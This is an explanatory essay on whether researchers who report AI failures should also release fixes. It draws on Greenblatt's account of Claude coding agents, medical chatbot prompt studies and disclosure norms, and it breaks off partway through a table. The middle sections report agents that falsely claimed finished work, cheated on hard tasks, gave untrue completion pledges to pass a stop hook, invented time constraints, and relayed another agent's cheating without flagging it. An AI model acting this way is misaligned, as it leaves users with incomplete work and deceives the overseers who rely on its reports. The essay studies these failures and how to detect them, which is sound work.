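# Should AI safety researchers who report deployment failures also release fixes?

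## The question, the terms and the positions

AI safety researchers spend much of their effort finding out how AI systems fail once people use them. They publish the evidence, and sometimes they add a fix. Suppose a researcher tests a chatbot that an advice service offers to tenants. When a tenant asks how long she has to contest an eviction, the chatbot confidently names a deadline. That deadline is wrong for many tenants, because the rule depends on where they live and the chatbot never asks. In her own copy of the set-up, the researcher adds two lines to the chatbot's instructions, telling it to ask where the user lives before naming a deadline and to admit when it is unsure. Over the next thirty conversations, the wrong deadlines mostly disappear. She now has solid evidence of a failure and a prompt that seems to help. Should she publish the prompt with the finding?

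Whether the researcher should publish her two-line fix is less obvious than it may look, even though publishing it would take almost no effort. Thirty conversations are a small sample, she does not run the service, and if she tests the chatbot again next year, she may be evaluating her own fix.

The researcher is an evaluator, meaning a person or body that tests an AI system and reports how it behaves. She is an outside (or third-party) evaluator because she does not work for the developer, the company that trained the underlying model and can change it. The advice service is the deployer. It built the model into a product and can rewrite the product's prompts and settings, but it cannot alter the training. She saw a deployment failure, which means harmful, dishonest or unreliable behaviour in real use or in a test that resembles real use. Her account of it, with evidence that others can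 check, is a failure report, whether she publishes it or sends it privately to the company. A mitigation is anything meant to make the failure rarer or less harmful, from a line of advice to tenants to a retrained model.

### Who finds failures, and what they can change

Academics, nonprofits, government institutes, company staff and security firms all write failure reports, but they differ greatly in their ability to fix what they report. Developers can do the most. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual measures: training the model further on human feedback or example answers, and filtering its inputs and outputs. Outside evaluators mostly work with the finished model. When the paper was written, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and the British government's AI Safety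 Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) had mainly tested such models through an API, the interface that lets a program send text to a model and receive its answers.

An outsider with that kind of access can usually still write a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The researcher's two lines would go in the system prompt. An outsider can also build a scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up its tasks and checks its work. A scaffold for the tenancy chatbot might look up the user's postcode in a table of local deadlines and block any answer that disagrees with the table. Neither changes what the model learned in training, and neither reaches tenants until the advice service adopts it or tenants paste the instructions in themselves.

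Some developers do let outsiders retrain their models. Some publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with the hardware can retrain a copy. Others sell limited retraining through their API. In both cases, the outsider repairs only a copy, and the service keeps running the original.

A developer's own staff are closer to the training than outsiders are, but not always close to the decision. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 survey of deliberate attempts to make AI systems misbehave, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues write that internal teams may never recommend anything as drastic as blocking a release, because they have conflicts of interest. Outside teams are more likely to recommend it but often have no power to carry it out. A security firm's client decides what the firm may test and how much of the system it may touch.

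### From recommendation to release

"Offering a fix" can mean an afternoon's work or a year's. The easiest fix to offer is a recommendation, which describes a mitigation without implementing it. For example, a researcher might write at the end of her paper that tenancy chatbots ought to ask where the user lives. Someone else then has to turn this into a prompt and find out whether it works.

A tested mitigation is one whose effect the researchers have measured and reported. To test hers, she would ask the chatbot the same four hundred questions with and without her two lines, then publish both error rates and any new problems the lines cause, such as refusals to answer simple questions. A released mitigation is a prompt, tool or patch that researchers publish for others to use as is. She might publish the exact two lines with a note on which model they suit.

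A careful researcher would take these steps in order, but people sometimes skip some. The researcher could release her prompt after the thirty conversations without measuring anything, or she could test it thoroughly and publish only the error rates. So someone can object to untested prompts without objecting to releasing fixes, and a paragraph might be enough to meet a demand that researchers "address mitigation".

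### What the existing guidance asks for

No settled rule in AI obliges the person who finds a failure to supply a fix. The closest thing to one is in the *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The guidelines say that if a paper presents a new attack that might give too much power to malicious people, "defenses and other mitigation strategies would be expected", and they describe this as normal practice in computer security. The journal TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) has the same sentence in its guidelines. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics also tells researchers whose work might open security holes to "recommend or implement ways to protect" against them, so recommending a protection without implementing it would be enough.

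These expectations are weakly enforced. The 2023 guidelines present ethics review mainly as a source of feedback for authors and reserve rejection for gross violations. When NeurIPS (2026) called for volunteer ethics reviewers, it repeated that acceptance depends only on the main reviews, although it wants the main reviewers to look beyond technical merit. The sentence about defences concerns attacks, where publication itself may help an attacker. The tenancy chatbot misleads people who ask it ordinary questions, without anyone attacking it. A paper about that failure does not help anyone do harm, so demanding a defence would need a different argument.

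It is also unclear whether computer security has quite the standard that NeurIPS attributes to it. USENIX, which runs a leading security conference, expects authors at its 2026 symposium to tell the "responsible parties" about a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, unless they have strong reasons to wait. Authors must state whom they told and what happened, and the organisers may reject a paper if its authors told no one and give no convincing reason. Authors must also explain how they limited the harms of their own research, but the guidelines leave developing the mitigation to the responsible parties. USENIX does reward people who go further. Its Internet Defense Prize, which Meta funds, goes to research with a working prototype, particularly for prevention and defence.

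The two positions are perhaps closer than they look. Security researchers practise coordinated disclosure, which means first reporting a flaw to whoever can fix it, then publishing once it is fixed or a set period has passed. When this works, a fix exists by the time the public hears of the flaw, and the finder need not have supplied it.

This custom had hardly reached research on language models when Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) looked for it in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*. They read 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacking and defending language systems, published between 2019 and 2024. None reported a coordinated disclosure, and 41 didn't discuss ethics at all. The lack of disclosure is partly because many of the papers used old models or ones the researchers had trained themselves, so there was no vendor to notify. But language models also differ from ordinary software,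 according to Lent and colleagues, because a flaw may run all through a model and retraining may cost too much. In that case there is no patch to write, and users need guidance on how to reduce the risk or live with it. Until the field has stricter ethics review, Lent and colleagues want authors to go further than USENIX asks and "provide viable defenses for the most vulnerable scenarios".

By contrast, ACL Rolling Review, the shared review service of the main language-processing conferences, advises reviewers not to mark a paper down because its results are negative. If something fails systematically where one could expect it to work, the advice says, the community needs to know. It also says that a paper only has to support the claims it makes, and that reviewers should list further experiments the authors "could also do" as suggestions, not as reasons to reject. The advice does not mention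 fixes, but under it a researcher who claims only that a chatbot misstates deadlines would only have to show that it does, not supply a fix.

Researchers publish about what one would expect under a weak norm. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 overview articles on AI security and privacy, and counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers. Security venues published about two attack papers for every defence paper. General AI venues were close to even, and at NeurIPS defence papers were in the majority. The count can't show whether the NeurIPS guidelines are responsible for this, because Zhang labelled each paper only by its main contribution. An attack paper with a good defence in its last section still counts as an attack paper.

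Red teams, the groups that try to make a system misbehave to find its faults, also disagree about where their job ends. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws, often in collaboration with developers, and did not mention repair. Feffer and colleagues looked at six public exercises, on systems that included GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. All six found risky behaviour, but none led to a decision to hold the model back. The developers proposed or applied mitigations, but they often withheld the specifics when a model was publicly available. There was also no standard for reporting whether the mitigations had worked, so outsiders frequently could not tell whether anyone had dealt with the problem. Feffer and colleagues therefore treat repair as part of the exercise, without specifying who should do it. Their questions for future red teams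 include who is in charge of implementing the mitigation and how anyone will evaluate its effect.

### The positions

The argument for releasing a fix is that users need help now. Tenants are already asking the chatbot about evictions, and a better model may be months away or may never come. Feffer and colleagues found that developers had mostly given a muted public response to papers on breaking their models' safeguards, and that most of the vulnerabilities persisted, even after some authors had contacted the companies. The researcher has nearly everything a repair needs, because she knows which questions cause the failure, has built a test that would show whether a change helps, and has probably tried several changes while investigating it. The best of those changes can protect users only if she releases it. If it is imperfect, she can publish its error rate with it and let deployers judge.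 Where a proper patch is impossible, her guidance may be the only help users get.

Those who would stop at the report reply that supplying a fix compromises the evaluator's independence. Once the service adopts her two lines, her next test of the chatbot is partly a test of her own work. Auditors call this a self-review threat, the risk that they judge leniently a system they helped to design or repair. She may also be bad at repairs. One good demonstration establishes a failure, but a defence, as Zhang observes, has to hold across many models, datasets and adapting attackers without making the system less useful, and universities are poorly placed to maintain it afterwards. A prompt that works in thirty conversations and fails in the next thousand gives the advice service false assurance, unwarranted confidence that the problem is solved, which could be worse than a known fault. Free workarounds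 also take pressure off the developer, which trained the model and earns money from it, and shift the work onto people who cannot fix the underlying cause. On this view, the report already contributes to the repair, because anyone with a candidate fix can test it against the evidence.

Others think the question has no general answer. They would first ask who can repair the system. If two lines in a system prompt cure the fault, the advice service can add them tomorrow, and withholding them looks unreasonable. If the fault comes from training, the prompt may only hide it, and the developer needs the report more than the tenants need the prompt. They would also ask how well the researcher tested the fix, since a test on four hundred paired questions is more reliable than one on thirty conversations, and who is paying her. An academic on a public grant gains little when a deployer adopts her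 prompt, while a firm that sells chatbot repairs may gain a customer from every failure it reports. Someone who holds this view can consistently release one fix and withhold another. But she may lack the facts she needs to decide, because it is often hard to tell from the model's answers alone whether a prompt has removed the cause of a failure or only hidden it.

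## An outside researcher's workarounds for coding agents that oversell their work

A coding agent is a language model that works through a software task on its own, editing files and running programs, and then reports what it did. The person who set the task often reads only that report. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) described how much such reports could differ from the work actually done. He posted his account in April on the forum LessWrong and on the site of Redwood Research, the AI safety nonprofit where he works.

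Greenblatt is an outside evaluator of Anthropic's Claude models and was also a frustrated customer. He needed the tasks done, so he kept adding instructions and checks until the agents mostly finished them. In his post, he describes both the failures and the workarounds, and argues that safety researchers should mostly leave this kind of repair to the companies.

### What he saw

Greenblatt worked mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left parts undone and then reported that it had finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially when no simple automatic test would show they were missing.

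In one case, Greenblatt asked the model to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets one operation pause while others continue. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests all passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it answered that it had not.

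Other failures were easier to miss. One agent ran a script to set up new machines and reported the job done even though the script had printed errors. Another built a set of multi-step questions that gave away one of the steps. It showed Greenblatt a neat sample without mentioning the flaw, but identified it immediately when he asked if there were any issues.

The cheating occurred on very hard tasks that had no clean automatic score. On some kinds of task, the researcher saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. In one case, he had several agents work in parallel towards a numerical target and asked another to merge their approaches. The merging agent did not clearly flag that one of them had reached its score by cheating, and he wasted time refining the result.

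Greenblatt calls the pattern apparent-success-seeking. He suspects it comes from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for attempts that score well. If graders cannot easily tell finished work from work that only looks finished, training will reward both. He doesn't think the models were sabotaging his work or following a hidden plan.

### How far one user's experience goes

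Greenblatt gives no count of runs and made no controlled comparison. He often left agents running unattended for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability, which he says probably makes the failures more common and more visible. He cannot always tell whether a model was cutting corners or couldn't do better. Some people had told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversold its work less, but he concentrated on Anthropic's models.

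Several commenters recognised the behaviour from their own work. One wrote that several times a week Opus 4.6 would break something and then describe the newly failing test as an old fault that it didn't need to fix. But people who reply to a post like this are not a random sample of users.

Two later studies supply the missing counts. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, cite Greenblatt's post and test something narrower. They asked twelve models to review sets of files that fitted comfortably within what each model could read, then checked the record of each run to see which files the agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one distinctive line of it. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file. In 80% of those incomplete runs, its report either claimed a full review or didn't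 mention the missed files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 work reports from real conversations between programmers and agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. So the failure is not unique to Greenblatt's way of working. Neither study measures how often it occurs on projects as long and hard to check as his.

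### The workarounds, in order

His first attempt was a skill, a file of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. In it, he told the agent in strong terms to be thorough and to overcome its bias towards stopping early, but the agent often ignored the skill.

The researcher next added an exit checklist, which made the agent reread its instructions before finishing and check that it had followed them. This helped somewhat, and it helped more once the agent also had to start a separate AI agent to review its work. But when the reviewer pointed out missing parts, the first agent sometimes used nonexistent time constraints as an excuse.

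The agent followed the checklist reasonably well only after Greenblatt added a stop hook, which is code that runs when an agent tries to finish. The hook blocked the agent from exiting until it had output a set sentence, something like a promise that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through the whole checklist. Sometimes the agent output the sentence when it was plainly untrue.

After that, he patched loopholes. The agent would fix a few of the problems the checklist turned up and skip the remaining steps, so he made it start again from the top each time. It would list problems as future work, so he told it, insistently, to fix them instead of documenting them. It also used any hint of hurry, or a budget, as an excuse to stop. He came to think that prompts should not mention time at all and that budgets should be higher than he would otherwise want.

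In the last layer, a planning agent separate from the working agent split the project into smaller tasks, reviewed the results and issued a new task for anything missing. Sometimes Greenblatt also had several agents attempt the same task and a reviewer pick the best result. To reduce cheating, he spelled out what would count as cheating and had reviewers check for it periodically. This often dealt with the worst cases, though milder exaggeration remained.

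The final set-up mostly worked. Greenblatt estimates that where the failures were worst, measures he had tailored to them resolved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and about 50% of a related one. He doesn't say which aspects he means or how he got these numbers, so the figures are best read as a practitioner's impression. The set-up also slowed the work and produced various kinds of bloat, and the agents' write-ups still fooled the reviewers to some extent. He expects that a general-purpose version, with no one adjusting it to each failure, would have done worse.

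The later studies are relevant to two of his layers. Smyth and colleagues required six models to hand parts of their reviews to subagents, which the main agent starts and directs. The agents then covered more files, but a large majority of the reviews that were still incomplete misled the reader. Delegation seems to get more of the work done without making the reports much more honest.

Yang and colleagues built a detector by giving a language model a list of the ways agents' reports typically go wrong and having it compare each report with the record of what the agent did. The detector scored 93 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed falsehoods and false alarms. The same model scored about 80 when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims. This fits Greenblatt's observation that reviewers catch more cheating when he tells them what kind to look for. Such a detector is a tested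 mitigation for misleading reports, although someone still has to finish the work.

Greenblatt's post describes his prompts and scaffold clearly enough for a programmer to build something similar, but it doesn't include the text of the prompts or the code of the scaffold. It is therefore a recommendation, and an untested one, because he gives no error rates. Anyone who followed it would have to rediscover the wording, which evidently mattered, since he mentions patching other wording problems that he doesn't list. One commenter had success with almost the opposite tone, telling Claude that incremental progress is valuable and that a failing test is useful information and not a personal failing. Neither of them ran a comparison, so a reader can't tell whether nagging the agent works better than encouraging it.

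### How quickly the checklist went out of date

By April 2026, five months after Opus 4.5 came out, Greenblatt had cut back his checklist. He thought the thorough version did more harm than good on the whole with Opus 4.6, because the model spent far too long on steps that achieved nothing. Without the thorough version, Opus 4.6 still skipped parts of tasks for no good reason, and he knew of no prompt that reliably produced something in between. He settled for a shorter checklist with separate checks in the scaffold, and often handed the remaining work to a new agent.

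His projects changed at about the same time as the model, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Another possible reason is that Opus 4.6 can take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, while Opus 4.5 can take in 200,000. Agents tended to stop early once they had used up much of that space, and Opus 4.6 took longer to reach that point. A checklist that helped Opus 4.5 finish when it was running low on space may only have distracted Opus 4.6 when it still had plenty left.

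Anthropic's advice to its customers also suggests that prompts become outdated quickly. The company launched Opus 4.7 within days of Greenblatt's post and warned that prompts written for earlier models could now produce unexpected results. Older models had interpreted instructions loosely or skipped some, whereas the new one took them literally, so it advised users to re-tune their prompts and scaffolds. Greenblatt had made his checklist repetitive and insistent because Opus 4.5 kept skipping steps. A model that followed every line might repeat the checklist far more often than he intended.

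The advice for Fable 5, a more capable model that followed later in 2026, was blunter. As quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it was that prompts and skills from earlier models were often too prescriptive, and that users should consider removing them if the model did better without them. By November, Anthropic had published *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, which included a section on reviewing instructions carried over from Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, models that were only months old.

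If Greenblatt had released his long checklist while Opus 4.5 was current, someone who adopted it and then upgraded to Opus 4.6 might have ended up worse off than someone who had never seen it, with no warning that anything had changed. Anyone who releases a prompt therefore needs to state which model it suits and when it was last tested. Anthropic can revise its advice with each launch, but a researcher who has moved on to other work probably won't. Still, a few months of help may be worth the small effort of pasting in a page of text.

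### The case for leaving it to the companies

Greenblatt thinks overselling is more than a minor nuisance because he expects AI companies to hand much of their safety research over to AI systems, and such research is hard to check. An agent that made weak safety research look sound could do great damage. Still, he has reservations about safety researchers working on the problem directly.

Companies already have commercial reasons to stop their agents overselling their work, because an agent that falsely reports success annoys paying customers and slows the companies' own research. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. An outsider who solves the problem first may only be doing what company staff would have done a little later. A fix also makes the product more useful and the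 company more successful, which Greenblatt generally counts as a harm because he thinks faster progress in AI capabilities is bad.

He would rather safety researchers worked on tasks where commercial pressure is weakest, such as conceptual research, where experts often disagree about whether an answer is good. He thinks similar misbehaviour is very likely to persist there. For ordinary software failures, he finds it more promising to push companies to shift effort from making models more capable to making them less sloppy.

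This is mainly an argument about how to spend research time, and it is weaker as an objection to releasing prompts that already exist. Greenblatt doesn't give it as his reason for leaving out his prompts. He had written them for his own use, so publishing them would have taken little work beyond some tidying. The effect on AI progress would probably have been small too, because Anthropic's engineers can write a checklist themselves. Other safety researchers who run agents on hard-to-check problems might have gained more, and he most wants their work to go well. The argument is stronger against a long project to train the behaviour out of a model, because the researcher would then be doing the developer's job.

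Greenblatt isn't confident in his conclusion. He thinks it would very likely be catastrophic if nobody ever solved the problem, and companies may mishandle it even by their own commercial standards. They may also solve only the part they need. If a company collected good training data for capabilities work that is easy to verify, its agents could become reliable at that work but stay about as unreliable at safety research as they are now.

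### Replies from the comments

One commenter had secondhand evidence that AI companies were already addressing the problem. At least a month before the post, a firm that builds training environments for Anthropic had told the commenter that Anthropic had new rules against some of these behaviours. The commenter then tried Opus 4.7 and found it less prone to several of them, particularly doing only part of the work.

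Another commenter, who recommended the post to the forum's readers, thought commercial pressure might have a wider effect than Greenblatt allowed. Users might notice that the apps they built with a new model were better, even if they couldn't say what had improved. But the commenter agreed that the pressure would be weaker where nobody could point to a specific fault.

An employee of an AI company wrote that the post had convinced them that current models are more misaligned, in Greenblatt's sense, than they had thought. They suggested that more safety researchers should help make AI systems good at alignment research, even though this overlaps with ordinary capabilities work and is "more socially awkward" for them. They also thought the field put too much effort into studying scheming, in which a model strategically undermines its training or oversight. Greenblatt replied that scheming should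 still get somewhat more effort than preparing for the handover, largely because the handover is harder to work on without also speeding up capabilities.

Another commenter thought researchers should measure scheming before trying to mitigate it. This person wrote that overselling is a real, observable problem on which companies are making progress, though perhaps not as fast as people are giving AI higher-stakes work. In the commenter's view, scheming did not seem to be happening yet, so there was not much to mitigate, and researchers should concentrate on making sure they would notice if it began.

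Greenblatt agreed that current models were very unlikely to be scheming, but he did not want to wait for clear measurements. He guessed that if AI systems were scheming by the time they could fully automate AI research, there would be only a 50% chance of evidence he would consider a smoking gun. Even with good evidence, companies might well keep using such models internally. He also expected that what people said about whether models were scheming would depend partly on whether they could see a plausible way to deal with it. Researchers who waited until the measurements were clear could end up rushing to respond.

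Researchers don't have to wait for overselling to appear, but measurement still matters because without counts it is hard to know whether a checklist has helped. Greenblatt's 80% and 50% figures might have settled a good deal if he had attached them to a defined task and a specific number of runs.

### What Anthropic said about later models

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it acknowledged that AI models sometimes claim progress on thin evidence and described this as a general problem. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in code it had written pass without comment. The company also added a feature to its coding tool that lets Claude plan a large job, run many subagents and verify the output before reporting back. This feature resembles Greenblatt's outer planning agent and supports his expectation that the company would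 build such things without outside help.

Anthropic's broader assessments were also mostly favourable. It rated misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, as low and similar to Opus 4.8's. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. However, Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In September, after Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests, Anthropic wrote that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models, probably because of changes to training. It added that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents showed.

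Such general ratings are hard to compare with Greenblatt's complaints, and he had already found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 worse in use than Anthropic's system cards had led him to expect. The file reviews by Smyth and colleagues are more specific. Opus 5 opened every file in 39 of its 100 runs. In 36 of the other 61, it claimed a complete review anyway, and in 25 it admitted the review was incomplete. Fable 5 opened every file in 47 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of the remaining 53. The study didn't include Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so it cannot show whether the rate has fallen. It does show that overselling was still common in the models of mid-2026, on tasks much easier to check than Greenblatt's.

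Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the model a clearer communicator than earlier versions. In the prompting guide, Anthropic acknowledges that the model still sometimes ends its turn before finishing a long task, more often at lower effort settings. The company provides system prompt text that includes the line "Please avoid stopping while you still owe work the user asked for." Greenblatt's first skill gave much the same instruction, and Opus 4.5 often ignored it. But the early stops Anthropic describes are more open than the ones he saw, because the model may end with a list of what remains or an offer to continue. The user can then see that the job is unfinished and ask for the rest.

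## Medical chatbot studies that test a safer prompt

A checklist like Greenblatt's is hard to test because long coding projects rarely repeat. Medical researchers can write a fixed set of patient cases, count how often a chatbot gets them wrong, then add a line to the prompt and run the same cases again. The patients are usually fictional, so the researchers have no duty to treat them, and the second run takes little extra work. Research teams have still handled the fix differently. One promoted its prompt as a practical safeguard. Another wrote a careful prompt and used it throughout its tests, but still advised against the product. A team that tested ChatGPT Health gave advice to patients but offered no prompt.

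### One line against invented diseases

In 2025, Mahmud Omar and a team from Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested whether chatbots would accept made-up medical information. They wrote fictional cases that each included one invented term, such as a nonexistent disease or lab test. A model failed if it treated the term as real and elaborated on it. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, the models did this routinely and confidently. The researchers then ran the cases again with one added line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate.

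The test covered 300 cases and six models. Without the warning, every model failed in at least half the cases. The worst, a version of DeepSeek, failed in more than 80%. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, did best. Medical Economics (2025) reports that the warning cut its failure rate from 53% to 23%. Across all six models, the rate fell from 65.9% to 44.2%, according to a summary by Respan, a software vendor. Adjusting the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their answers are, didn't help.

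Eyal Klang, one of the senior authors, said the warning cut the errors "nearly in half". It cut them by more than half for GPT-4o but by only a third across the six models, so a hospital running one of the others could easily have seen a smaller reduction than he described. Even with the warning, the models elaborated on the invented term in about 44% of cases. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that such prompts reduced the problem without eliminating it, and that no single remedy is enough.

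The warning may also lead a model to treat true details as errors, such as a rare but real diagnosis. Every case in this test contained a false term, so the researchers could not measure how often the model wrongly flagged fully accurate cases.

Omar's team hoped that hospitals, developers and regulators would use the fake-term method to test their own systems. The method may be more useful than the warning itself. A hospital can invent fifty terms and run its own model with and without the warning to find out whether it works there. It can also repeat the test when the model changes, because prompt fixes go out of date quickly. Newer models may still need the warning. In a 2026 follow-up that Respan describes, GPT-5 failed 65% of the time without it, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

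Invented terms are only one source of false information in chatbots' answers. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a larger study of nine models, which found that models could also repeat false medical claims from realistic hospital notes and social media discussions.

Another Mount Sinai-led team tested short reminders against a different failure, in which a model obeys an unsafe clinical instruction. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the team gave 20 open-weight models 601 prepared cases and asked them to choose between safe and potentially harmful actions. The reminders encouraged the model to verify the request or pass it to someone more senior. With them, harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

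The researchers also repeated each request ten times. In about a fifth of these groups of ten, the type of answer varied, and some groups included both safe and harmful choices. A single safe answer after adding a reminder is therefore weak evidence that the reminder works. The researchers called the work a proof of concept and did not estimate the risk in working hospitals, where the model wouldn't be given a list of options.

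### A prompt for therapists that its authors did not recommend

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, asked whether language models could replace therapists. They wanted to give the models the best possible chance, so that nobody could blame a poor result on the prompt. They drew 17 common features of good care from ten guidance documents and therapy manuals, mostly from or recommended by American and British health bodies. They put these features into what they called a "steel-man" system prompt, after the practice of arguing against the strongest version of an opposing view.

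The prompt gave the model the role of an expert therapist and described good therapy, including empathy, shared decisions and hospital care when necessary. It included warnings not to stigmatise clients, collude with delusions, enable suicidal ideation or mania, or reinforce hallucinations. It also included advice to redirect clients often, for example by challenging their thinking.

Moore and colleagues wrote ten test messages, two for each of five symptoms, and sometimes placed them after excerpts from real therapy sessions. They tested GPT-4o and several of Meta's Llama models. They reported that the safer prompt improved the answers dramatically, but every model responded appropriately less than 80% of the time overall. Sixteen human therapists who saw the messages without the excerpts responded appropriately 93% of the time.

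The models handled delusions worst, with GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responding appropriately only about 45% of the time. When a client believed they were dead, every model asked them to say more, but none told them they were alive, despite the instruction about delusions. A separate test of attitudes, also with the prompt, included questions about whether the model would be willing to work closely with a person described as having a mental illness. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%.

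The researchers also tested five commercial therapy chatbots, which answered only about half of the messages appropriately. They could not set those chatbots' system prompts, so they couldn't measure how much their own prompt would have helped these products.

A better prompt might reduce the dangerous answers, but Moore and colleagues argued that the remaining failures were too dangerous and that some of the problem had nothing to do with wording. Therapy sometimes requires confrontation, whereas developers train models in ways that tend to make them agreeable. A therapist may also have to arrange a hospital stay or work with a client's other carers. The researchers think the relationship needs a human with an identity and something at stake, which a prompt can't supply. They also asked other researchers not to treat their tests as a benchmark to optimise.

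Moore and colleagues did release the prompt, though, and anyone can copy the full text from the paper's appendix. A start-up could paste it into a chatbot and truthfully advertise instructions based on clinical guidelines. The chatbot would probably improve, but it might still answer a fifth of dangerous messages badly. Because the paper also includes the failure rates and a clear conclusion, a buyer who reads it can see that the advertisement is misleading.

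The best reply to them is that a better prompt is an improvement for people who will talk to a chatbot whatever researchers advise. Millions already use these chatbots, and only 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it, according to a figure Moore and colleagues cite. They acknowledge the shortage but think the stakes justify restrictions. They also discuss a trial in which some common symptoms fell more among people using a specially trained chatbot than among people on a waiting list. The trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and clinicians reviewed every message, so it doesn't show that a chatbot would be safe for the clients who worried Moore and colleagues most.

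### ChatGPT Health and the disputed 52%

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, in January 2026. The following month, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai published the first independent safety evaluation of it in *Nature Medicine*. They tested its triage, or advice on how urgently a person needs care. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), they wrote 60 cases, and three doctors agreed on the right level of urgency for each. They collected 960 answers by testing 16 versions of each case, varying details such as the patient's race and insurance and whether someone played down the symptoms.

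ChatGPT Health handled obvious emergencies such as strokes well. But its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergency answers, and AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* adds that it was too cautious in 65% of non-urgent ones. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7. The tool's suicide-crisis alerts also appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when people described how they would hurt themselves.

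When it published these findings, Mount Sinai advised people with worsening or worrying symptoms, such as chest pain or shortness of breath, to seek care directly, and people thinking of self-harm to contact a crisis line or go to an emergency department. The team planned to test later versions but didn't offer OpenAI a replacement prompt.

It may have been wise to wait, because other researchers soon questioned what the 52% meant. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) traced the figure to four of the 60 cases, the only ones for which an emergency department was the single correct answer. Two described asthma attacks and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each case had 16 versions, giving 64 answers in total, and 33 of those were not urgent enough. Of the 33, 28 were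 answers to the asthma cases, and a doctor who reviewed the material for the study did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department.

The original test also required the chatbot to choose one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the four cases on six leading models, though not on ChatGPT Health. In the original format, 17% of the answers were not urgent enough. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. When the models had to choose a letter for the same rewritten cases, it was 21%.

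The free answers looked worse partly because of how the researchers had to score them. A typical answer to one diabetes case told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The researchers scored this as advice to get care within 24 to 48 hours. A real patient could have replied with the readings and received firmer advice.

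A fix meant to lower the original 52% could therefore have targeted the wrong problem. For example, an instruction to send every doubtful case to the emergency department would probably have lowered that figure, but also sent even more people with minor complaints there. Ramaswamy's team had released its cases and answers, so other researchers could examine the problem before anyone built a fix around it.

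Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested their own prompt, in which they told the model to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon someone must see the patient. With this prompt, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 88.3%, the two best results in the paper. They published the prompt but called the work preliminary. They had run it only once and warned that instructions can raise or lower accuracy.

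Newer models still vary a good deal in triage, and there is no agreed fix. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested answers to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The cases differ from those in the ChatGPT Health study, so the rates can't show whether triage has improved since then.

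### When a lower error rate does more harm

All of these studies measured errors per answer. The number of people harmed also depends on how many people ask and how many act on a wrong answer without checking it. A fix can give false assurance if it makes people use the chatbot more or check its answers less.

In an invented example, a health chatbot receives 10,000 questions a month and gets 10% of them wrong. One user in five acts on a wrong answer without checking. A new prompt halves the error rate to 5%.

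| Situation | Questions a month | Wrong answers | Share acted on | People who act on a wrong answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the fix | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
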